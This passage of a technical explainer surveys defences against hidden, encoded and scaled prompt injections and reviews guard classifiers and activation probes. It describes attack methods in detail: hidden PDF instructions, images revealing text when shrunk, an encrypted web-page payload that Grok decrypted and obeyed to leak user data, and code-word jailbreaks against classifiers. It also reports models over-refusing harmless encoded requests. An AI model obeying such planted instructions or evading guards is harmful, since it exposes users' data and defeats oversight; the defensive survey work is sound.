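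Rendering avoids this weakness by converting every page to an image. The system gives the model either that image or the text extracted from it by optical character recognition (OCR), so the model never receives anything that doesn't appear on the page. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, provided the operator applies it to documents of every length. However, it is slow. Rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds per academic paper on their hardware.

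A system can also extract the text, apply OCR as well, and compare the two. Murray (2025) built a tool that does this, described in *PhantomLint*. For each block of extracted text, it

1. checks whether any phrase resembles a known hidden instruction, such as a request for a positive review;
2. if so, finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and renders it;
3. applies OCR to that area;
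4. raises an alarm if the suspicious phrase includes words that the OCR output lacks.

The method doesn't depend on how someone hid the text. It detected the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's synthetic files and in all 113 real documents he found online, 65 of which were CVs. On 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, for a false positive rate of 0.092%. The check took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop.

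PhantomLint would probably miss much of what Liu and Ming planted. It examines only text that resembles an instruction, so it would skip a false claim in a news article. Its comparison also ignores word order, so "umbrellas raincoats forbidden allowed" would match the visible list. Checking every block of text, including its word order, would cover both cases, but it would take longer and probably raise many more false alarms, since extractors often scramble ordinary tables and columns.

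Static scanning is much faster because it doesn't render anything. Liu and Ming's scanner checks the file's structure for features that can make the two texts differ, such as replacement text or a font without a Unicode table. It averaged under 0.3 seconds per paper, or less than 24 minutes for the 4,722 papers in their sample, compared with more than 26 hours for rendering and OCR. Many ordinary files also have these features, as the table shows.

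| Family | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The figure for fonts is high mainly because LaTeX, a typesetting system many researchers use, often embeds fonts without a Unicode table. The scanner rated all of these font findings, in about 320 papers, as high-confidence. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of them at random and all were harmless, so such a finding is not a reason to block a file.

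An operator can scan every file and render only those that the scanner flags. At most 10% of the academic papers had any finding, so this would take about 2.3 seconds per paper on average (0.3 to scan, plus 10% of the 20 to render) instead of 20. The risk is that the scanner passes a file it should have flagged. Liu and Ming tested each rule on the gap it was written for, which shows that the rules work but not how many new methods they would catch. The scanner flagged five of seven samples from an independent toolkit. The two it missed used metadata and invisible Unicode characters, and normalising the extracted text would deal with the invisible characters. Rendering every page is safer where a wrong reading could do serious harm, as with contracts or medical records.

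### Training a detector on file structure

A learned detector might recognise combinations of features that fixed rules miss. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a benchmark for such detectors, *CrackedPDFs*, with 29,322 generated PDFs. About a third contain hidden instructions, and the rest are harmless, including files made from the same base documents as the attacks. All versions of a base document go in the same set, either training or test, so a detector can't succeed by memorising the document.

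Their best detector combines features of the file's structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. This gives an F1 score of 0.960, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged files that contain an attack) and recall (the share of attacks caught). Meta's Prompt Guard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the attacks.

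Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that converting a PDF to plain text discards evidence that a guard needs. This is plausible, but their comparison with Prompt Guard doesn't prove it, because their detector had trained on the benchmark and Prompt Guard had not. Models that used only the document's structure also did poorly, and the better of the two had an F1 of 0.651. A simple classifier trained only on the text scored perfectly, but it had learned to recognise marker phrases that the generator left in the attack files. The researchers removed those markers from the text that their main detector used.

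The false positive rate of 4.0% would also be a problem in practice. If one PDF in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, then out of 10,000 files the detector would flag about 10 real attacks and 400 harmless files. All the test files were synthetic, one page long and produced by a single generator, and real files vary far more. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left one kind of attack out of the training data, the detector ranked the attack above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Like the static scanner, such a detector is more useful for choosing which files to render than for blocking them.

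### Where OCR goes wrong

Rendering and comparison both rely on OCR to read the page. Traditional OCR programs identify characters by their shapes. Many newer systems use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and these models sometimes correct the text they read. For example, one may transcribe "umbrlela" as "umbrella".

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured how often systems correct altered text instead of transcribing it as written. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, and had 15 systems transcribe them. olmOCR, a vision-language model built for OCR, had restored normal spelling in 58.6% of the scrambled English words it got wrong, compared with 0% for the two traditional programs. Since olmOCR got only 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, it restored about 2.8% of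 all of them. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so not all vision-language models do this.

The alterations also caused errors in words that Lee and colleagues had not changed. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on these words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. In a separate test, the model had to read one highlighted word, and most of its unrelated answers were other words from the same page.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella et al., 2026) distinguishes misreadings, such as reading a faded "e" as "c", from hallucinations, which are words that fit the context but have no visual basis in the image. A misreading usually leaves a visible oddity that a reviewer can recognise, but a hallucinated word looks normal.

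A corrected spelling is often harmless or even helpful to a guard, but it causes errors when OCR output is compared with extracted text. If the page and the extracted text both have "umbrlela" and the OCR output has "umbrella", the comparison reports a difference that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR, or a carefully chosen specialised model, for literal transcription. They tested clean, computer-generated pages, so the results may not hold for scans or handwriting.

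Traditional OCR has its own weaknesses. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms came from letters outside the English alphabet, and the third from very small print. OCR can also read text that people can't, such as nearly white letters on a white background. Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas before applying OCR, so the output is closer to what a person would notice.

Neither OCR nor text extraction is therefore enough by itself. A guard that runs only on OCR output misses text hidden in the file, which still reaches the model if the model receives extracted text. If the model receives page images instead, a guard that runs only on extracted text misses words in scans and pictures. As with typed text, the guard should check the version the model receives, and the operator can compare it with the other version to check whether a person would see the same thing.

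### Images that change when they shrink

An image can also show one thing to a person and another to a model, because many systems resize images before a model processes them. Shrinking an image combines several pixels into one, which removes fine detail and leaves broad differences in brightness. Take a row of eight pixels with these brightness values:

90, 10, 90, 10, 110, 30, 110, 30.

At full size, the stripes dominate because neighbouring pixels differ by at least 80. If software averages each group of four pixels, the row becomes 50, 70. The stripes disappear, leaving a step from darker to lighter that was hard to notice before. In a whole image, steps like this can form letters.

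In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether shrinking an image can reveal a concealed instruction to a model. They made 300 images of textured scenes containing concealed instructions and asked four commercial models to describe each one, including any text. An attack succeeded if the model did not report the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after shrinking. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64, where each pixel replaces 64 original ones. It fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128, 6.85% at 224 × 224 and 5.60% at 336 × 336.

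The effect is therefore mostly limited to severe shrinking. Zhao and colleagues describe 64 × 64 as a stress test and don't assume that deployed models work at that size. A model that reads an instruction also may not follow it. When the researchers placed the images on web pages used by two AI agents, the agents took a relevant harmful action in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for images from a simpler method.

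Ordinary image processing gave no protection. In a separate test on 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67–69% of the time after resampling, smoothing, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking. This is probably because most of these operations remove fine detail but keep the broad pattern, which contains the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector called ScaleGuard, which compares the image at 512 pixels with nine smaller versions (three sizes, each made with three resizing methods). It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the 512-pixel one. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. They then gave the attacker access to the detector for one round of retraining, and on 40 new images ScaleGuard reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. A stricter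 judge of what counts as reading the instruction gave much lower rates, but ScaleGuard still reduced them, from 15.7% to 5.7% on the first set of images and from 17.5% to 7.5% on the second.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 matched harmless images in the first test and none of the 40 in the second. These samples are small, and even with 70 images the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. The detector also has to examine ten versions of each image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes. An attacker with more than one round of retraining might also do better.

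ScaleGuard tries several image sizes because it isn't given the size the model will use. An operator who runs the model can find out that size, and should give the guard the exact pixels that the model receives after all resizing, cropping and compression. The guard's own software must not resize them again, or the two inputs will differ. With a hosted model, the operator can first shrink images to a size that the vendor documents as acceptable without further resizing, then send the same file to the guard and the model. If the vendor doesn't disclose how it processes images, the operator can fall back on comparing several sizes. Likewise, the system should render each PDF page once and use that image everywhere.

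### When the person sees what the assistant does not

It can be just as dangerous when the person sees something that the model doesn't also receive. In December 2025, Roy Paz and colleagues at the security company LayerX built a web page with a custom font whose letter shapes didn't match the stored letters. The stored text was mostly fan fiction about a video game, but the screen showed instructions that would have given an attacker control of the reader's computer.

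When asked whether the page was safe, all 11 assistants tested, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, judged it from the stored text and found no problem. A user who checked with an assistant first would have been worse off than one who didn't, because the assistant's answer made the instructions look trustworthy.

Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (March 2026) brought the case to a wider audience. LayerX claims in its summary that the method compromises every AI system on the market, but the test covered only 11 assistants, all of which fetched the page's code without displaying it. An assistant that works from a screenshot would receive the same letters as the user, although it might still misjudge them.

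According to Paz, Microsoft accepted the report and fully addressed the problem. Google gave it a high priority but later closed it, and the other vendors considered the attack social engineering and therefore outside the scope of model security. That classification is defensible because the attack deceives a person and doesn't make the model break a rule, but the assistant still gave a confident answer about a page it had never displayed.

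In Liu and Ming's terms, the extraction was incomplete because it omitted what the person could see. PhantomLint's comparison would not be enough here, since it checks for extracted words missing from the image but not for visible words missing from the extracted text. A comparison has to check for both. If an assistant can't render a page, it can still tell the user that it has read only the underlying text, and it should not call the page safe.

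## Decoding encoded text before judging it

Normalising look-alikes and invisible characters does not change a Base64 string, which consists of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The model may be able to decode the string when the guard can't. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that character encoding was one of four kinds of attack that succeeded in a 2024 competition in which entrants attacked models behind several layers of filters.

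### Why a model can read what its guard cannot

Pretraining text includes a lot of encoded material, such as email attachments and web addresses, so a large model can learn common encodings from it. Refusal training contains far less encoded material. In an early account from 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt called this problem "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training never covered. A small guard model may not have learned the encoding at all.

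Models differ in which encodings they can read. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. None could read Base64, but all four could read text in look-alike letters, with success rates of 88–98%. Three read mathematical bold letters (a separate Unicode alphabet) perfectly, while the fourth, Mistral, couldn't read them at all. These results don't extend to frontier models, some of which were already answering harmful requests in cipher in 2024. An operator can find out which encodings matter by asking the protected model to restate some harmless encoded sentences.

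*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a similar test on two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher tested. The guards may have failed to decode the prompts, or they may have decoded them and still returned "safe". More training on verdicts could help only in the second case.

To separate these explanations, the team trained a probe on the guards' activations for plain prompts, then ran it on encoded versions. The probe seemed to detect harmful content in 17 of 19 encodings for one guard and 12 of 19 for the other, but correcting for prompt length reduced these counts to 6 and 7. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and encoding preserved the difference, so the probe could use length alone. After further checks, only one failure of judgement held up for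 both guards. When text had invisible characters between the letters, the guards recovered the content of 8 and 7 prompts per 100, respectively, but let them through. The probe gave no usable signal for true ciphers, so it remains unknown whether the guards understand any of them.

Decoding the text outside the guard should help in either case, because the guard then judges plain text. *DecipherGuard* fixed much of Llama Guard's weakness this way. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a larger effect for its own classifier, which caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 prompts without preprocessing and all 100 with preprocessing and decoding. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.63, where anything above 0.25 counted as harmful. This is close to a best case, because the test used only one encoding and the preprocessing included a decoder for it.

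### The decoding loop

A real message may use an encoding that nobody announced, or several on top of one another. The system therefore has to search for encoded passages and keep decoding until there is nothing left to decode:

1. Normalise the characters, but leave capitals and digits as they are.
2. Look for passages that have the form of a known encoding.
3. Decode each one, and keep the result if it is plausible text.
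4. Run the keyword filter and the guard on the new version.
5. Start again with that version, until a pass changes nothing or reaches a limit.

Base64 is case-sensitive and uses digits as well as letters, so a filter that lowercases text or turns digits back into letters before decoding would corrupt the string.

If *x*₀ is the original message, *D* is one pass of decoding and *g* is the guard's score, the loop computes *x*ₖ₊₁ = *D*(*x*ₖ) until the text stops changing at some *x*ₙ. The system then acts on

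score = max(*g*(*x*₀), *g*(*x*₁), …, *g*(*x*ₙ)).

Keeping the earlier versions protects against a decoder that damages part of the message.

Suppose a customer of the shop that forbids talk of umbrellas encodes "Pack an umbrella" in Base64, URL-encodes the result, and sends it. URL encoding replaces certain characters with a percent sign and a two-digit code, so "=" becomes "%3D".

| Pass | Text at the start | Encoding found | Keyword filter |
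|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UGFjayBhbiB1bWJyZWxsYQ%3D%3D | URL encoding | no match |
| 2 | UGFjayBhbiB1bWJyZWxsYQ== | Base64 | no match |
| 3 | Pack an umbrella | none, so the loop stops | match |

A system that tried Base64 decoding once and then URL decoding once would have stopped at the second row, because the percent signs make the first string invalid Base64. Adding encoded words to the list of forbidden terms would not have worked well either, because Base64 processes text in groups of three bytes, so the same word comes out differently depending on where it starts. For example, "umbrella" encoded by itself is "dW1icmVsbGE=", which appears nowhere in the table.

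Every Base64 or URL decoding makes the text shorter, so a loop with only these two decoders always ends. But a decompressor can expand a small file to an enormous size, and a decoder that reverses text would flip the message back and forth forever. It is therefore better to try each cipher once, outside the loop, on a separate copy of the text, and keep only results that look like language.

The system also needs limits on decoding depth, output size and time. Five layers, ten times the original size and a fraction of a second would be reasonable starting values for a chat assistant, though nobody seems to have tested which values work best. If a message reaches a limit, the system should report "incomplete" rather than "no match", just as it should not count a skipped check as a pass.

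Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, show what a scanner misses without such a loop. They studied AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf, and part of their defence scans product descriptions for instructions aimed at the agent. They list which forms of text the scanner handles:

| Form of the text | Detected without a decoder? |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letters, full-width letters, zero-width characters | yes |
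| HTML entities (codes for characters in web pages) | yes |
| Text inside comments or code blocks | yes |
| Identifiers split across several fields | partly |
| Base64 | no |
| URL encoding | no |
| Compound encodings, such as compressed text inside Base64 | not tested |

For compound encodings, Louck and colleagues also recommend decoding until nothing changes and rescanning at every level, but they leave this as future engineering work. The extra scans should add little delay. Their scanner took an average of 15.6 milliseconds per merchant response on a laptop without a graphics processor, so scanning all three versions in the umbrella example would take about 47 milliseconds, compared with hundreds for a call to a language model. Running a large guard model on every version would take much longer.

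### Hashes, keys and attached files

A lot of harmless text looks like encoded text. The word "umbrella" is valid Base64 because it has eight characters, all in the Base64 alphabet. It decodes to six bytes, BA 66 EB 7A 59 5A in hexadecimal. The first byte can't begin a UTF-8 character, so the decoder should discard the result and keep the original word.

The same test removes most hashes and randomly generated keys. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable characters in basic English text, so *n* random bytes all look printable with probability

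(95/256)ⁿ.

A common type of hash has 32 bytes, and the odds that 32 random bytes are all printable ASCII are about 1 in 60 trillion. For six bytes the odds are 1 in 383, and a long document contains many short candidates. Ignoring Base64 candidates shorter than 16 characters lowers the odds to at most about 1 in 147,000, but the decoder then also skips short words encoded by themselves, such as "umbrella", which is 12 characters in Base64. An operator might allow shorter candidates and rely on the guard to ignore occasional nonsense. For languages that don't use the basic Latin alphabet, the decoder should instead check whether the bytes are valid UTF-8 and resemble words.

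Some keys do decode to readable text. JSON Web Tokens, which many websites use to keep people logged in, contain account details in a variant of Base64. Scanning them is harmless, but the system shouldn't copy the decoded details into its logs.

An attached image or PDF may also arrive as a long Base64 string. Most file types start with a recognisable series of bytes, so the decoder can identify the file and pass it to the software that handles documents and images. Treating the file as text that failed to decode would be a mistake, because the model might be able to open it.

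### Counting characters per token

Decoders recognise only the encodings that their developers included. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a filter that can notice unfamiliar encodings too. It relies on the extra tokens that byte-pair encoding needs for unfamiliar text. In the toy vocabulary, "raining" is the two tokens rain·ing. Shifting each letter three places along the alphabet gives "udlqlqj", to which none of the merges apply, so it takes seven tokens. The filter computes

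CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags a text if this falls below a threshold. The plain word has a CPT of 3.5 and the shifted one has a CPT of 1.

For the passage that Zychlinski and Kainan shifted in the same way, GPT-4o's tokeniser gives 613/128 = 4.79 characters per token for the original and 613/294 = 2.09 for the shifted version. Their threshold for that tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the shifted version. The calculation takes almost no time, since the system has to tokenise the text anyway.

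The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets, each in its original form and in five encodings. The table shows how accurately the filter separated encoded prompts from originals.

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Reversed text | Base64, Caesar cipher, binary, digits for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% for each |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% for each |
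| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% for each |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% for each |

The filter had the same accuracy on four very different encodings, probably because it caught nearly all the encoded prompts and most of its errors were on ordinary prompts, which are the same in every comparison. If so, an accuracy of 99.6% on equal numbers of encoded and ordinary prompts means that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary ones. The corresponding figures are 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. These rates are acceptable for choosing which messages to examine, but at 0.8% a service that blocked every flagged message would turn away 8,000 of every million ordinary prompts.

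Zychlinski and Kainan do not describe a separate set of test prompts, but overfitting is a minor concern with a single threshold and so many prompts. A bigger concern is that real traffic contains much more than English prompts. GPT-4o's tokeniser never puts more than three digits in a token, so a list of phone numbers would usually fall below the threshold and cause a false alarm. Program code, which they did not test separately, would probably also cause false alarms because it has many short symbols and abbreviations.

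Chinese and Arabic cause a sharp drop in the filter's ability to tell ordinary text from encoded text. To deal with this, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's tokeniser, which often needs several tokens for one Chinese character. Decoding each token separately and adding up the lengths gives more characters than the text contains. They compute

Σ len(decode(*t*)) / len(text), summed over all tokens *t*.

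The ratio is 1 for text in the Latin alphabet and greater than 1 for Chinese or Arabic, so the filter can exempt text in those languages. For the paper's Chinese example of three characters and six tokens, the ratio is at least 2. The check does not help with languages that use the Latin alphabet but are rare in the tokeniser's training data. Text in these languages would have a ratio close to 1 and a low CPT, so the filter would probably treat it as encoded. Exempted text still needs another check, because the paper's tests did not include encoded Chinese or Arabic.

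The filter reportedly works on prompts as short as three tokens. This matters because averaging over a whole message can hide an encoded part. If a message has 1,950 ordinary tokens at 4.79 characters each and 50 encoded ones at 2.09, the overall CPT is 4.72. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest sliding a short window along the text, and give five tokens as an example. A window that short would often raise false alarms, because ordinary text can contain several short words in a row. The first five tokens of "I am at a bus stop" cover 13 characters, a CPT of 2.6. A longer window would be more reliable, and the operator should set the threshold using ordinary messages from the application.

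### When the assistant does the decoding

Encryption defeats both methods. The filter may flag a passage as unusual, but no list of decoders can recover the content without the key. In August 2026, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa described an attack on xAI's assistant Grok that used a web page containing encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its code tool and followed them, sending the user's personal data to the attacker. According to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), the attack still worked on 20 August, although xAI had known about it since June.

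SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* attributes the failure to guardrails that scan input as static text without running code or decrypting anything. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Защиту Grok обошли с помощью зашифрованных инструкций* (2026) that the decrypted instructions came back to the model as the output of its own tool, where the filter that had checked the page couldn't check them. Adversa had earlier used a similar technique on Google's Gemini, which has since become more resistant, but Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

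A more powerful scanner in front of the model would not fully solve this. To decrypt the page, it would have to follow the directions written on it, which means doing much of the model's work. Fairoze and colleagues (2026), whose result Zhang and colleagues summarise, proved that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. They also built prompts that the model can decipher but a limited filter can't, and used them to get past four production systems and 14 open guards.

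However, the decrypted text became readable when the tool returned it. A safeguard should therefore treat every tool result as new input and run the decoding loop and the guard on it before the model receives it. In the umbrella example, the keyword filter would find nothing on the encrypted page but would match the code tool's output, "Tell the customer to pack an umbrella". This extends Schwarz's principle of distrusting transformed content to the assistant's own tools. The system should also record where the text came from, so that anything computed from an untrusted web page remains untrusted.

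A second check can still fail if the guard misjudges the text it receives. In the attack on Gemini, the instruction was inside decrypted text that looked like an error message. The operator should also restrict what the assistant can do after processing untrusted text. Grok leaked the data by opening a link that contained it, so a rule against putting personal data in outgoing links would have stopped that step even if every filter had missed the instruction.

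### Decoding, flagging or refusing

Decoding is the most precise response, because the guard can allow a harmless message and block a harmful one in the same encoding. If the system can't decode the text, the operator has to choose between flagging it and refusing it. Refusal looks safe in tests that use only harmful prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested each model with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, first in plain text and then in look-alike letters with a note announcing the encoding. The table shows how often the models refused.

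| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alikes, harmful | Look-alikes, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused nearly every request written in look-alike letters, which made it seem the safest model on the harmful ones. The note accompanying those requests explains part of the over-refusal. When the researchers attached the note to plain text, they found that it caused most of the loss of ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in two of the four models, while the altered letters caused it in a third.

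More training helped on encoded text, but performance stayed about as far behind plain text as before. Over the three stages of a published training recipe, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 20 to 46 percentage points on encoded text and from 55 to 80 on plain text. Giving the model the decoded text instead of the encoded text might avoid the problem, since all four models distinguished harmful from harmless requests better in plain text, but the study did not test this.

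The right policy for undecodable text depends on what the assistant is for. A shop's customers have little reason to send long unreadable strings, so its assistant can ask them to rephrase. A coding assistant routinely receives keys, hashes and compressed data, so it can't refuse them. It can flag the message and answer with code execution and web access switched off, or replace the unreadable passage with a placeholder if the task doesn't need the passage. Switching off the tools prevents the model from using them to decrypt the passage, but the model may still work out a simple cipher without them. The guard then has no decoded input to check, and the remaining evidence is in the model's activations and its reply, which may also be encoded.

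## Judging the whole exchange and the model's internal activations

A guard that can't decode a message can still check the model's reply. But the reply may be impossible to judge alone, because its meaning can depend on what the user wrote earlier.

Suppose the shop that forbids talk of umbrellas receives this message: "We call the black thing in our hall the tulip. It's going to rain tomorrow, so what should I take to work?" The assistant replies, "Take the tulip, and shake it dry before you put it away." Anyone who reads both can tell that the assistant recommended an umbrella. A guard could miss this if it checks only the message, which is a question about wet weather that "a raincoat" would answer acceptably, or only the reply, which looks like odd advice about a flower. Normalising or decoding the text wouldn't help, because both are already in plain English.

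### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic's first system was vulnerable to this problem because it judged the prompt and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one guard model that reads the prompt and another that reads the reply as the protected model writes it. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The shop's rules might forbid recommending umbrellas and permit explaining a weather forecast. Including permitted categories limits over-refusal. A language model writes training examples from the rules, and further steps translate, paraphrase or disguise them.

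The designers anticipated code words and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code, so that the output classifier would mostly judge plain language. Later testing by Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses. A prompt could scatter a request across harmless material for the model to reassemble, or the model could answer in substitute terms and metaphors that could be understood only with the prompt.

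The tests were mainly for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a domain. A novice carrying out a long and dangerous process needs many correct answers, so one lucky reply is much less useful. In the 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% with the first generation, and that a bug bounty turned up one universal jailbreak.

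The exchange classifier replaced the separate judgements. It assesses the prompt first, then reads the reply alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens, while the model is still writing. In the tulip example, the message would probably still pass, but the classifier would have a reason to stop the reply once the advice made the meaning clear. Cunningham and colleagues did this without any special training, by giving their input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, the reply as well as the prompt. The change increased compute by 50% because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

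Stopping a reply partway also depends on the surrounding software. In the 2025 test, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that an error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Operators should therefore test what reaches the user as well as what the classifier flags.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities and two

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each design, using eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The paper reports no margins of error, so the last column below adds 95% Poisson intervals, the standard range for a rate based on a count of rare events.

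| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3–21 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1–28 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. A third would have raised it from 9 to 13 per million. If the two designs were equally weak, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every query as independent, while a skilled tester may send thousands of variations on one idea.

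The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, since earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. If the choice of model does matter, it could favour either system, because Opus 4 might refuse more attacks by itself or might be better at writing coded answers.

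Like the counts, the time testers needed favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and by the testers' own estimates these took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Because that is a single case, the better argument for the exchange classifier is still that it has the prompt available when it judges the reply. An operator can try this with an off-the-shelf guard by passing it the conversation along with the reply.

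### Escalating only suspicious exchanges

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes only what it flags to a large one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first threshold can be low.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If running the large classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

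1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that. With newer models and other optimisations, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

No participant in the bounty programme found a single attack that got the cascade to answer all eight questions in detail. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the bounty result was a poor guide to what a determined expert could do, and the equivalent result for the final system deserves little more weight.

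The first stage used most of the compute, so the next step was to replace its small classifier with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute fell from 0.43 units to roughly 0.055, matching the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the saving was about 40-fold.

### How the probe works

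The probe gives a score at every token, so it can stop a reply partway. At token *t* it computes

*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*).

The learned weights *W*, the constant *b* and the function σ, which converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, work as in the simple probe described earlier. But ψₜ joins the model's activations at token *t* from every layer, not just a middle one. The part in brackets is the logit, *z*ₜ. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

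Scores for single tokens are erratic. The word "canopy" might raise an umbrella probe's score in a sentence about a four-poster bed. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the last *M* tokens:

z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*.

A probe might average its logits over a window of four tokens and raise a flag when the average is above 0. The logits −3, −3, 8, −3 average −0.25, so the single spike does not raise a flag. The logits −3, 2, 3, 2 average 1, so the probe raises a flag even though no logit is above 3. A window that is too long can miss a short harmful passage because it averages the passage with the surrounding text. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

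Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same harmless question about the weather, and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to *e* raised to its smoothed logit. A token at +3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one at −4, so the opening has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a large effect.

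On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the best probe let through roughly 1.4% and almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. When the final system escalates an exchange, it therefore uses both:

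*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The flag rate of 0.05% given earlier comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic. The 0.38% reported in 2025 is a poor baseline for judging the probe's effect on this rate, because the team's own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little compute.

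### What a probe inherits from the model

A probe reads the protected model's own activations, so the two can't have a tokeniser mismatch. If the model pieces "umb-rella" together, its activations may represent the word's meaning even though the whole word never appears in the text. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output.

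That is plausible, but the published tests don't isolate it. In those tests, the probe ran by itself on recorded attacks, while the bounty testers faced the probe and a classifier together. Someone with a copy of the protected model could compute its activations and search for text that keeps the probe's score low. The probe also depends on how the model interprets the input. If the model can't make sense of a broken word, its activations may not represent an umbrella for the probe to detect, though the model's answer is then less likely to be useful.

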